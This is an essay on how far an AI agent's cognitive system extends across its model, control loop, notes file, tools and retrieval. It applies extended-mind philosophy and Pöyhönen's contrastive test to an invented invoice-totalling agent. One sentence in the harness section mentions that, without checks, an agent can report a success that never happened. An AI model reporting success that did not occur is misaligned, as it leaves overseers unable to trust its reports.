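# Where the boundary of a cognitive system falls when an AI model uses tools, memory and retrieval

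## What a scaffolded model is made of, and why its boundary is disputed

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation of it. Most products that use one have other parts too. A coding assistant or research agent also has code that runs the model repeatedly, files that carry notes between sessions, document stores, search tools, and perhaps a calculator. Engineers call everything around the model its scaffold or, increasingly, its harness. When such an agent gets something right, we can ask which parts did the cognitive work and which only supported it, as a desk supports a mathematician's work.

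Here, a cognitive system is the set of components that together produce and explain a cognitive capacity, as opposed to whatever merely surrounds or supplies them. A component is any separable part of the whole, such as the model, a file or a tool. The dispute is about which components belong in that set. Philosophers have argued about the same question since the 1990s for people who use notebooks and pocket calculators. They had an obvious starting point in the skull, even if they wanted to extend the boundary beyond it, but software has no such default.

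### One call to the model

A model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a single call, it receives a sequence of tokens and uses its parameters, or weights, to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The weights are a very large collection of numbers that developers set during training. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the computation repeats on the longer sequence until a stopping condition is met. The model can take into account only a limited length of text at once, called its context window.

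Calling a model doesn't change its weights, which is why *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "stateless inference engine". A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding software resends the earlier messages with each new one. If the software omits them, the model has no trace of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a bare model's *working memory* with its context window and places its long-term knowledge in the weights, which only further training can change. Information in the weights is parametric memory. External memory is information that another component stores and the scaffold adds to the input when the task calls for it.

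*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of scaffolds to three weaknesses in models. First, the context window is finite, and memory across sessions is weak or absent. Second, models tend to work out long procedures afresh each time, with varying results. Third, their interactions with outside services are brittle when guided only by free-form prompting.

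### What the scaffold adds

A scaffolded model runs in a loop. Control code assembles an input and calls the model. If the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a tool and some arguments, ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. The model never operates the calculator or the file system directly, and it receives their results only as text in its context window.

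*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) argues that a harness has four essential elements, and supports each by considering what would happen without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without a tool interface, the model can't perceive or change anything outside its context window. Without context management, the code that selects what enters the window and what drops out, tool outputs and test results accumulate and obscure the useful information. Without control mechanisms such as limits and checks, an agent can report a success that never happened and nothing will catch the error. The paper treats memory files and verifiers as more robust ways of doing the same four jobs. Retrievers, the search components that pull relevant passages out of a document store, presumably fit this description too. These thought experiments define a harness but don't settle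 which parts belong to the cognitive system. A part could be indispensable to the product and still only support the thinking, as a desk does for the person working at it.

Ren and colleagues compress all this into a short notation. At time $t$ the agent's configuration is

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts and standing instructions $p_t$, memory $m_t$ with the rules for reading and updating it, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ with their interfaces, and the remaining control logic $g_t$, such as routing, scheduling or safety constraints. There is also an execution state $X_t$, which covers what is in play during a run: intermediate plans, short-term working memory, cached computations. If $a_t$ is the next action, its probability is $\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}(a_t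 \mid X_t)$. The configuration fixes the policy $\pi$, and the execution state is what the policy responds to.

Yet Ren and colleagues exclude $X_t$ from the agent because systems typically discard it when a task ends. This boundary sorts parts by how long they last, which is sensible for a survey about lasting self-improvement. But someone who wants to know why the agent gave a particular answer may care most about the text that was in the context window at the time. The formulas also omit electric power, presumably because no engineer would think of listing it. Zhou and colleagues explicitly treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and they make no claim about what a mind consists of.

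### The invoice agent

In an invented case, an agent has to total three invoices from one supplier and name the currency. The amounts are 1,200, 1,350 and 1,650, so the right total is 4,200. The invoices show no currency sign. The agent has seven components.

| Component | What it holds or does |
|---|---|
| Model | Produces text: requests to the tools, then the answer |
| Control loop | Builds each input, carries out each request, stops the run |
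| Notes file | Holds a line from an earlier session: this supplier bills in euros |
| Document store | Holds the three invoices |
| Calculator | Returns the sum of the numbers it receives |
| Web search tool | Returns search results on request |
| Power supply | Keeps the hardware running |

The run takes three calls to the model. The control loop starts every input with the notes file, the task and a list of the available tools. In the first call, the model produces a request for the supplier's invoices. The loop fetches them from the store and puts their text into the second input, and the model produces a request to the calculator with the three amounts. The calculator returns 4,200. The loop includes that figure in the third input, and the model produces "4,200 euros". Since this output contains no further request, the loop delivers it as the answer and stops. The model did not request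 a web search in any of the calls.

In the notation above, $\theta$ is the model, $m$ includes the notes file, and $\mathcal{T}$ includes the calculator. The document store could count as either memory or tools, and the notation has no symbol for the power supply.

### Otto's notebook

The modern debate about such cases starts from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), whose first example is the computer game Tetris. Players have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a neural implant rotated the shape at the same speed as the button, this would seem to be cognitive processing, so the button cannot be disqualified merely because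 it is outside the head. Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that a process in the world is part of cognition if we would count it as cognition without hesitation if it happened in the head. The player and screen form a coupled system in which each acts on the other, and removing the outer part lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would.

The claim so far, known as extended cognition, is about processes. Clark and Chalmers then extend it to beliefs, and this further claim is the thesis of the extended mind. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her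 memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, a duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook lists 51st Street by mistake, and who therefore walks there. On this view, the two men have different beliefs even though the only present difference between them is what is written in their notebooks.

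Not every notebook would qualify. Otto's meets four conditions: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs subliminally. They expect the Internet to fail several of the conditions, except for people who rely unusually heavily on computers. That exception covers more people now than when they wrote. They also allow that some intermediate cases have no definite answer.

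Gertler distinguishes the two theses by example, illustrating the one about processing with a calculator that somebody always carries and consistently uses, and the one about belief with Otto's notebook. Wheeler points out that Clark typically drops the distinction between cognition and mind in later work. It is worth keeping for the invoice agent, because we can ask whether the adding took place partly in the calculator without asking whether the agent believes anything. The line about euros in the notes file, however, raises the question of belief directly.

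Some engineers now treat Otto's conditions almost as a specification. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) makes an external store eligible as an agent's working memory if reading and writing are fast relative to a reasoning step. A store inside the agent's own process, at about 100 microseconds per access, qualifies, while a store across a network, at about 110 milliseconds, counts as an external tool. Fast access is necessary but not sufficient, since the loop must also consult the store. This emphasis on speed fits poorly with Clark and Chalmers's argument. They describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has only a low-bandwidth link to the rest of her thinking, and conclude that she still has a belief about the museum's address if she can retrieve it without a struggle. By that standard, a delay of a tenth of a second should not by itself disqualify a store.

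Parity is also only one argument for the conclusion. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) lists two others. One is that psychology would become more unified and fruitful if it treated external parts as part of the cognitive system. The other is that brain and environment are so tightly intertwined in some tasks that they form a single system. The second argument doesn't require the notebook to resemble a memory. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, argues that external structures are useful precisely because they differ from internal ones, so pointing out the differences is no objection.

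### Used, or included?

One can accept nearly everything about Otto's habits and still hold that his mind is in his head. Rupert (2004) sets out this alternative in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* as the hypothesis of embedded cognition. According to this hypothesis, thinking depends very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on outside props, which the organism uses without their becoming part of its thinking. For example, someone alone in a room with a best friend can turn and speak to her without a detailed inner picture of the room, because a quick look for the only other living thing is enough. The room simplifies the computation without becoming part of the person's thinking. On this view, Otto believes that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that it is 53rd Street when he reads it.

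Rupert defends this account by appealing to conservatism, the principle that if two hypotheses both explain the evidence, we should prefer the one that changes existing theory less. Clark and Chalmers had already objected that this account adds an unnecessary step, a belief about a notebook, to every explanation of what Otto does. Taking the notebook away would not settle the dispute, since both sides predict that Otto would then fail to find the museum.

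Rupert also warns against inferring that one thing is part of another because we need it to understand the other. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. A rule that combined two things into one system whenever one helped us understand the other could produce far too many systems, many of them extremely short-lived. Rupert intends this as an objection to the rule, but short-lived systems are fairly normal in software, where an agent may exist for one task and then vanish. The warning applies to any criterion based on explanation, including Samuli Pöyhönen's differential influence criterion, which admits all and only the components needed to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another.

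Adams and Aizawa object more bluntly in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They parody Clark as holding that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that a thing is part of a thinker because it interacts closely and reliably with the thinker. The neurons that lead into a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, so the debate needs a "mark of the cognitive", a statement of what distinguishes cognitive processes from others. They propose that cognition must involve nonderived content, meaning representations whose meaning does not rest on a social convention. Words on paper fail that condition. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of the matter.

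Rowlands answers that defenders of extension are not confusing anything. They are arguing that something once classed as an accompaniment of cognition is in fact part of it, and citing the old classification cannot refute an argument for changing it. This seems right, but the argument then depends on a criterion for what counts as cognitive. Rowlands admits this, and thinks the standard objections all stem from the lack of one. That lack is a bigger problem for a scaffolded model than for a person with a tool. Adams and Aizawa could assume that the mathematician thinks and ask only about the pencil. With a language model there is no such agreed starting point, because whether anything inside it has nonderived content is itself disputed.

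If Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, it is unclear where to stop. Rupert raises the case of telephone directory assistance, which is always available to Otto and easy to reach, and Otto accepts whatever number the operator gives him. By the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, he therefore already believes the phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past conscious endorsement excludes the numbers, but it makes belief depend on an internal act of endorsement, which restores the special status of what is inside the head that the whole argument was supposed to remove. Philosophers call the worry that everything will count as part of the mind "cognitive bloat". Rowlands would prevent it by requiring ownership, since a cognitive state has to belong to someone and nobody owns the directory's entries as thoughts. In the invoice agent, the closest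 equivalent to directory assistance is the web search tool, which is available at every step and whose results would enter the same window as the notes file, also as text.

### What hangs on the answer

The boundary matters first for assigning credit. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a case in which adding explicit reasoning and verification steps took a model from failing to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to playing reasonably well. Whether "the model can play Hanabi" is true then depends on what counts as the player, and a buyer who gets the model without the added steps will not get the same play. For a similar reason, de Macedo complains that loose use of the word *harness* stops engineers from comparing systems or crediting good design.

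Blame also depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the line in the notes file had said dollars, the agent would have answered "4,200 dollars" with every component working as designed. If the file is part of the cognitive system, the system had a false belief, much as Twin Otto did. If the system only uses the file, it drew the right conclusion from a bad document, and anyone looking for the fault should start with how the line got into the file.

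Belief is the hardest of the three. Some philosophers hold that language agents have beliefs stored in such files. Inga still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street while she is asleep, but between sessions the agent's line about euros is stored on a disk with no model call running, and a newer model may process it in the next session.

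## The contrastive test: which components explain the difference

In *Explanatory power of extended cognition* (2014), Pöyhönen turns the dispute over cognitive boundaries into a question about explanation. Psychologists who want to explain a capacity, such as remembering routes, need to know which factors to include, but they seldom need to know whether a notebook is cognitive in itself. He therefore sets aside the question of whether a notebook or a file can hold a belief. Stories like Otto's appeal to our sense of how to use the everyday word "belief", and he sees no reason why a scientific theory should respect that sense. To decide which factors belong in an explanation, he uses a theory from the philosophy of science.

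### Explaining a difference

The theory is James Woodward's, from 2003, and its name, the contrastive-counterfactual theory, describes its two main ideas. The contrastive idea is that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and the two must exclude each other. The counterfactual idea is that a cause explains an effect only if the effect would have been different had someone intervened to change the cause. Pöyhönen writes the pattern as

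$$x\,[x'] \ \text{because of}\ y\,[y']$$

which means that a variable $X$ has the value $x$ rather than $x'$ because another variable $Y$ has the value $y$ rather than $y'$. In the invoice agent, $X$ could be the currency in the answer and $Y$ the currency in the notes file. The agent answered in euros rather than dollars because the line in the file read "euros" rather than "dollars".

Intervening on a component shows whether it explains an answer or only helps predict it. Suppose the agent's software writes "EUR" in a log after every answer in euros. Anyone who sees the log can infer the currency, but editing the log would not change the answer, so the log entry doesn't explain it. The entry lacks the relation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as difference-making, in which one variable makes a difference to another if interventions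 on the first can change the value of the second.

On this view, understanding something means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, strengthen their connections with one another. That knowledge, unlike a list of good and bad navigators, lets them infer how a person's ability to navigate would change if the strengthening process changed.

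It also follows that people explain why some feature of spatial memory has one value rather than another, not spatial memory as such. Similarly, the question "Why did the agent answer 4,200 euros?" is incomplete until we specify a foil, the alternative answer we are comparing it with. If the foil is 4,620 euros, we should look at the calculator, and if it is 4,200 dollars, we should look at the notes file.

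### What shapes an output and what permits it

Giere's *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* (2002) supplies the other half of the criterion. Giere had spent time at the Indiana University Cyclotron Facility, where physicists fired light ions at heavy nuclei. He treats the whole facility as one cognitive system that gathers data, made up of the accelerator, the detectors, the computers and the people working on the experiment. This makes it hard to say where the system stops, because the accelerator needs electricity from a plant that burns coal from mines in Montana.

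Giere excludes the mines by distinguishing features that influence which output the system produces, in scientifically relevant ways, from features that merely make any output possible. The person at the control panel who keeps the beam coherent affects the quality of the data. Electricity lets the machine run but doesn't affect which data it produces. Distance doesn't matter either. Giere says that if the facility sent its data to a computer at the University of Montana and got them back after processing, the system would extend to Montana. He is even inclined to include anything that contributes to the specific quality of the output when nobody designed it to or knows that it does.

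This distinction works only once we specify the output. In *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition*, Giere considers experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN and concludes, less confidently, that scientific cognitive systems have "very fuzzy boundaries". He reasons that a claim does not count as scientific knowledge until somebody publishes it, so the system that produces this knowledge must include the wider scientific community and its publishing institutions. The output at the cyclotron was data, and far more things make a difference to public knowledge than to data.

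Pöyhönen finds Giere's idea plausible but somewhat vague, and uses Woodward's theory to make it precise. A factor $Y$ is relevant to $X$ if and only if the difference between $y$ and $y'$ explains the difference between $x$ and $x'$. A factor fails this condition and is irrelevant if changing it has no effect on $X$. A factor also fails if it has the same value in the fact and the foil, and Pöyhönen calls this a causal background factor. A background factor that the system could not run without, such as electric power, is an enabling condition.

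Under his differential influence criterion, a cognitive system should include all and only the mechanistic components we need to explain the contrasts between a given set of explananda (the things we want to explain) and their foils.

### Running the test

One can turn the criterion into a procedure:

1. Fix the explananda: decide which outcomes or capacities need explaining.
2. State each one as a contrast, with its foil.
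3. Intervene on one component and leave the others as they are.
4. See whether the outcome moves from the fact to the foil.
5. Include the component if it explains at least one of the contrasts, and otherwise leave it out.

Pöyhönen's main example is spatial memory. Suppose we want to know why one rat takes the short route through a maze while another wanders. Changes to the structure of the hippocampus, the levels of its chemical messengers or the strengthening of its connections all produce fine-grained differences in how well animals find their way, so the hippocampus belongs to the cognitive system. A rat needs its heart just as much, but the heart is not part of that system, because it beats in both rats and stopping it would not make either rat navigate like the other.

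Which components count depends heavily on the choice of foil. If we asked why the rat is navigating rather than dead, the heart would be an excellent explanation. Pöyhönen can exclude the heart because psychologists don't ask that question, and he acknowledges that the boundary is relative to the questions under study.

Raindrops hitting his office window fail the test for a different reason. They are causally connected to his perceptual system, but they make no difference to the contrasts that interest scientists. The criterion prevents cognitive bloat by excluding things like the raindrops and the heart.

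The criterion does allow some extension. In tactile-vision substitution, a blind person wears a camera on the head, and a display unit on the tongue turns the camera's image into a pattern of touch. The wearer regains part of the ability to perceive objects at a distance, with a spatial and temporal resolution that depends in non-trivial ways on the device. A feature of the camera or the tongue unit may well explain why the wearer perceives two separate bars rather than a single blur, so these parts pass the test.

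Arithmetic on paper is a cleaner case. Giere discusses a person who multiplies 456 by 789 by writing the partial products 4,104, 3,648 and 3,192 in staggered rows and adding them up to get 359,784. He counts the written figures as part of the system that does the multiplying. They also count under the contrastive test, because if someone changed the first row to 4,204 while the person looked away, the result would be 359,884. The pencil that Adams and Aizawa joked about doesn't count, because a pen would have given the same product.

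### The invoice agent, component by component

For the invoice agent, the explananda are the amount and the currency in its answer, and the foils are another amount and another currency. To keep the case simple, we assume that the model copies the calculator's figure without checking it. We also assume that the sampling procedure always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. With ordinary random sampling, we would have to repeat each run many times and compare how often each answer appeared.

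| Component | Intervention | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Alter it so that it copies 1,650 as 1,560 in its request to the calculator | 4,110 euros | Include |
| Control loop | Make it cut off the third invoice when it builds the second input | 2,550 euros | Include |
| Notes file | Change "euros" to "dollars" | 4,200 dollars | Include |
| Document store | Change one invoice from 1,650 to 1,850 | 4,400 euros | Passes, but the invoices may be inputs |
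| Calculator | Make it add 10% to every sum | 4,620 euros | Include |
| Web search tool | Change the results it would return | 4,200 euros | Exclude: irrelevant in this run |
| Power supply | None: it has the same value in both outcomes | 4,200 euros | Exclude: enabling condition |

Some of these verdicts are less certain than they look in the table. A model that checked the arithmetic might notice that 4,620 is wrong and answer 4,200, in which case the 10% fault would not change the answer. So whether the calculator passes depends partly on the model that uses it.

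The power supply is hard to exclude. Cutting it gives no answer, and "no answer" is not among the foils. But a dip in voltage could corrupt a number in the computer's memory and turn 4,200 into something else, and then the power supply would explain why the agent gave one amount rather than another. We can't dismiss this as a malfunction, because a calculator that adds 10% is malfunctioning too. A better reason to exclude the power supply draws on Pöyhönen's remark that the heart affects cognition only coarsely while the hippocampus affects it in subtle ways. The agent's answer is whatever number the calculator returns, whether 5,000 or 17, but no such pattern connects the voltage with the amount. The criterion needs to require this systematic dependence, which its formal statement doesn't mention.

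The test also does not determine what makes a system cognitive. We could use it to separate the parts of a washing machine that explain why the shirts came out grey from those that merely let the drum turn. We start with a capacity we already regard as cognitive, such as working out a total, and use the test to find the parts that explain the outcome. Adams and Aizawa could therefore accept every row of the table and still deny that anything cognitive happens in the calculator.

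Someone sympathetic to embedded cognition could agree that the mechanism behind the answer includes the calculator and the notes file, but insist that the cognitive system is the model alone. Pöyhönen considers the equivalent position about brains and finds it coherent but of little value. On Woodward's theory, an explanation's power depends on which factors we include in the mechanism, so drawing a separate boundary around the "system" would add nothing to it. Pöyhönen also asks for a reason to prefer the conservative boundary. For people, one can at least point to the unity of the organism. A defender of the model-only view would need a comparable reason for drawing the boundary at the weights.

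### Parts that have little in common

The components that pass the test are a neural network, some ordinary control code, a line of text and a calculator. An older objection to extended cognition is that no legitimate scientific category could cover things so different. Adams and Aizawa point out that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list than of those in the middle.

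In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert supports the objection with experiments on pairs of words. Subjects learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, so that John is now married to Mary. Subjects learn the new pairs much more slowly than the old ones, apparently because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. A subject with a notepad would not have this trouble, since she could write down the new list and read from it.

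Rupert also cites an effect that improves memory. Bobrow and Bower gave one group of people sentences linking two words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and asked another group to make up their own. The second group later recalled the pairs better. Rupert sees no reason to expect the same advantage when people can look up the pairs in a notebook. He thinks a category of "memory" broad enough to cover both brains and notebooks would explain very little.

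Pöyhönen calls arguments of this type heterogeneity objections and reconstructs them as follows. Scientific concepts should refer to natural kinds, groupings that reflect the real causal structure of the world. Processes inside the head differ causally from those outside it, so a single natural kind should not cover both. Extended cognition requires a kind that covers both, so we should reject it.

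He rejects the claim that extended cognition requires such a kind. The parts of one mechanism don't have to belong to the same kind, and he calls the assumption that they must a "grain-size error". On Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, which Pöyhönen takes to be widely accepted in the philosophy of psychology, a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. That mechanism can have very dissimilar parts. The mechanisms behind many psychiatric disorders, for instance, include social factors as well as processes in the brain. So a calculator and a language model can be parts of one mechanism without resembling each other, just as a camera and a tongue can.

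This reply seems right for claims about mechanisms, but it doesn't fully answer Rupert. Clark and Chalmers said that if we use "belief" widely enough to cover Otto's notebook entry, the word picks out something more like a natural kind. That claim is about the entry itself, which they put in the same category as Inga's memory, and the experiments on word pairs count against it. Pöyhönen suspects that the confusion comes from mixing claims about belief with claims about cognitive processing. Separating them is also useful for software, where the notes file and the weights can both be part of the system that names the currency without belonging to a single kind called memory.

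Pöyhönen defends extended systems against arguments from natural kinds, but he does not use natural kinds to support them. His reason comes from Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), which argues that we cannot decide which mechanisms define a kind, or where one mechanism ends and another begins, without relying partly on convention. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, something counts as part of the mechanism for protein synthesis because it is relevant to making proteins. Within the invoice agent, the calculator is part of the mechanism for getting the amount right but not of the mechanism for getting the currency right. We therefore have to decide what we want to explain before we can find kinds by looking for mechanisms, which is why the procedure begins with the explananda.

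### Are the invoices part of the system?

The document store clearly passed the test in the table. If we change 1,650 to 1,850 on one invoice, the total rises by exactly 200. But it would be strange to say that the invoices are part of the system that adds them up. By the same reasoning, every sentence a person reads would become part of the reader. Earlier causes would qualify too, such as the supplier's decision to charge 1,650. As Rupert warned in discussing Germany and Poland, a thing can help explain an outcome without being part of what produced it.

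The criterion applies only to *mechanistic components*, which rules out the supplier's decision. That decision happened before the run and affects the answer only through the document it produced. But this restriction can't settle the status of the invoices, because we are trying to find out whether they are components.

On the parallel question about perception, Pöyhönen says that psychologists usually want to explain general capacities, such as the ability to recognise classes of objects by sight, rather than how one particular object in the environment relates to cognitive processing. He adds that such explanations should usually not depend on whether the image on the retina came from a natural scene or a photograph. The outermost relevant variables therefore tend to lie at the sense organs, and the objects themselves stay outside the system.

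The remark about photographs excludes too much if we apply it to an agent. Everything reaches the model as text in its context window, and the model would respond the same way to "4,200" whether a calculator produced the figure or a person typed it. If insensitivity to the source put the invoices outside the system, it would also put the calculator and the notes file outside. It would exclude the camera in tactile-vision substitution too, because the camera affects the wearer only through the tongue unit, and a computer could generate the same pattern of touch. Yet Pöyhönen treats the external parts of that device as a plausible case of extension.

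His point about general capacities works better. The camera stays the same while the scenes change, and its properties help explain what the wearer can perceive across all of them. Similarly, suppose we want to explain the agent's ability to total any batch of invoices correctly, rather than 10% too high. The calculator explains that contrast, because a faulty one makes the agent wrong about batch after batch. No single invoice explains it. When we change an invoice to 1,850, the agent answers 4,400, which is now the correct total, so we have changed the task but not the agent's capacity.

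But applying the test to a general capacity instead of one answer changes other results too. Web search was irrelevant in the run we considered because the model never requested it. Over a year of work, the agent may meet many suppliers that aren't in the notes file and may look up their currencies online. Web search would then explain some of its successes and failures, so it would pass the test. The line about euros becomes less important because it concerns only one supplier, but the notes file as a whole still matters.

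The move also depends on whose questions we are answering. Psychologists may have little interest in one person's response to one object, but an accountant who finds a payment of 4,400 where she expected 4,200 wants that particular result explained, and so does an engineer tracing the fault. For them, the altered invoice is the explanation, and a general account of the agent's capacities would not help much. They can still call the invoice an input, but they need a reason other than lack of interest in particular cases.

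Other document stores are harder to exclude even when we ask about general capacities. An agent might answer employees' questions by looking things up in the company handbook, which stays the same while the questions change. If somebody replaced the handbook with last year's edition, the agent would give wrong answers to many different questions, about holidays, expenses and parental leave. The handbook has the role the camera had in the earlier case, and the employee's question is the target. Pöyhönen's reply therefore gives a reason to exclude documents that a task is about, but not documents that an agent relies on across many tasks.

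Nothing in the software marks this difference. Invoices and handbooks may sit in the same store, the same code may fetch them, and both end up as text in the same window. A document's role depends on the task. If an employee asks the agent to proofread the handbook, the task is now about the handbook, and altering a sentence in it changes what the agent ought to report. If the task is to work out what the company owes, rather than to total the documents in the store, a wrong figure in a stored invoice makes the agent's answer wrong, just as the wrong currency in the notes file did.

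Rupert's telephone directory shows that the test can let very large objects into the system. If we want to explain how Otto can reach anyone whose number is listed, the directory passes, because a wrong entry would connect him to a stranger. This is less absurd than saying that Otto believes every number in it, and Pöyhönen's criterion makes no claim about his beliefs. An agent with web search could bring in a much larger object. Most web pages would explain very few of the contrasts in the agent's performance, but the criterion sets no minimum number. Pöyhönen's limit is a practical one, since each added variable makes it harder to keep track of how the variables depend on one another, and at some point the larger system is less useful as an explanation.

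## How the boundary moves with the question asked

Pöyhönen's criterion can be applied only after someone decides what needs explaining. When the invoice agent answered "4,200 euros", the power supply stayed outside the system because the question was why the agent gave that answer rather than another. But suppose the agent runs every night, and an engineer wants to know why it answered on Monday rather than crashing as it did on Tuesday, when the mains failed. The power supply explains this difference, and the line about euros is irrelevant because the agent would have answered whatever the currency.

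| Component | Why 4,200 rather than another amount? | Why euros rather than dollars? | Why an answer rather than none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Include | Include | Include |
| Control loop | Include | Include | Include |
| Notes file | Exclude | Include | Exclude |
| Calculator | Include | Exclude | Include, if a failed request can stop the run |
| Power supply | Exclude | Exclude | Include |

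In the last column, the power supply's coarse influence is no longer a reason to exclude it, because the outcome, whether the agent answers at all, is just as coarse.

Staying switched on is not normally a cognitive capacity, so nobody has to conclude that the power supply thinks. But this means that our choice of question, rather than any feature of the power supply, keeps it out of the cognitive system. The verdicts are still not a matter of taste, because once an engineer has fixed her question, whether cutting the power stops the answer is a matter of fact.

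### Five ways for an explanation to be good

If several questions are legitimate, we need a way to compare the explanations that different boundaries give. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, distinguish five dimensions on which one explanation can be better than another. They build on the same contrastive theory as Pöyhönen, so an explanation is powerful to the extent that it lets people answer what-if questions. Its power depends on how many of these questions people can answer, how important the questions are, how reliable the answers are and how easily people can work them out.

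*Non-sensitivity* is how well the dependence holds when other things change. "A calculator that adds 10% makes the agent's total 10% too high" is a sensitive claim, because it fails if someone installs a model that checks the arithmetic. *Precision* is how exactly the explanation specifies the outcome and its foils. "Raising an invoice by 200 raises the total by 200" is more precise than "the invoices affect the total". *Factual accuracy* is how well the explanation avoids distorting idealisations, such as assuming that the model always picks the most probable token. *Degree of integration* is how well the explanation fits with the rest of scientific knowledge, and *cognitive salience* is how easy it is to grasp and use.

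These virtues often conflict. A more precise description of a dependence tends to hold under fewer conditions, which makes it less non-sensitive. An idealised explanation may be salient, in that it is easy to work with, but too inaccurate for practical use. Moving the boundary of a system changes the balance, since each added component brings in dependencies previously hidden in the background but makes the explanation somewhat less salient.

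The five virtues may not all be of the same kind. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, separates a "factive" dimension, which concerns how an explanation relates to reality, from a pragmatic one, which concerns how it relates to the people who use it. Salience looks pragmatic, because if we leave a component out only because the full picture is too complicated, the omission tells us about our own limits rather than about the component. Pöyhönen acknowledges that salience and integration may seem more pragmatic than the rest, but he includes them because they affect how many inferences scientists can draw in practice.

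### Memory in the laboratory and at home

Pöyhönen applies the five virtues to a long-running disagreement among memory researchers. Psychologists in the laboratory tradition ask people to recall lists of digits, words or nonsense syllables. They vary the delay between learning and recall, keep everything else as constant as they can, and obtain a forgetting curve, which relates the delay to the amount people remember. The curve is very precise, but it is also sensitive, since the relationship may break down outside the laboratory. Treating nonsense syllables as typical of what people remember also involves some idealisation. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that a century of such work had produced hardly any results relevant to memory in real life.

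Neisser and others studied everyday memory instead and found new things to explain. Memory for kinds of events seems to help people solve problems, while memory for particular events seems to support social coordination and a stable sense of identity. Accuracy, which is among the main things laboratory researchers measure, is rarely people's main aim when they remember things in daily life.

Married people often use each other as memory aids, and in conversation they may put together a memory that neither could have produced alone. Psychologists call this transactive memory. Suppose we want to explain why a couple can name the hotel where they stayed twenty years ago, rather than only the town. The explanation may depend on what the husband remembers and how he responds to his wife's prompts. For this question, the wife's memory system alone is too small a unit, so Pöyhönen includes her husband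 in the system.

Pöyhönen thinks a sceptic can often treat a couple as two separate systems that exchange remarks, but not when the partners interact in complicated ways. To explain what they remember together, the sceptic would then have to work out how each partner's remarks trigger the other's recall, and would end up describing the larger mechanism anyway.

Studying the larger system also has drawbacks. Researchers have less control over a conversation at home than over a word list, so it is harder to rule out other causes. Explanations that stop at the skin also tend to fit better with existing science, because psychologists and social scientists have long divided their subject matter at that boundary. Pöyhönen concludes that the two traditions have different strengths, suit different questions and often complement each other.

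He concludes from this that accepting extended cognition commits us to the idea that extended systems are coherent, but gives us little guidance on whether a particular spouse, notebook or calculator belongs in a particular explanation. He therefore proposes treating extended cognition as a strategy for classifying cognitive phenomena rather than as a hypothesis that is true or false. Researchers can test the specific theories that the strategy leads them to, but not the strategy itself. This seems a fair description of how the couples research works, though he more or less admits that it doesn't answer philosophers who want to know whether the mind really extends into the world.

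### A bare model or the whole product

Researchers who study language models also have to choose where to draw the boundary. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, distinguishes a model that only predicts text from a product in which the model can also use a search engine or run code. Someone choosing a maths tutor needs to know which of the two gets the sums right. A cognitive scientist may want to know whether exposure to language is enough to produce theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. She should study the model alone, because if the system also needed a separate working memory to pass her tests, its success would not show that language is enough.

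Studying a model without tools, external memory or retrieval gives researchers something like the control they have in a memory laboratory. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a small network that researchers trained only on sequences of Othello moves. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they edited this internal representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Interventions this precise are unusual, and the book finds almost no evidence of this kind for agents studied while they interact with their surroundings.

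But a study confined to the weights can miss what an agent relies on. The same book points out that an agent doesn't need to hold a complete model of its surroundings in its internal activity, since it can keep a map in a file and consult it. The model then belongs to the whole system, and someone who searched only the weights might wrongly conclude that the agent had no map.

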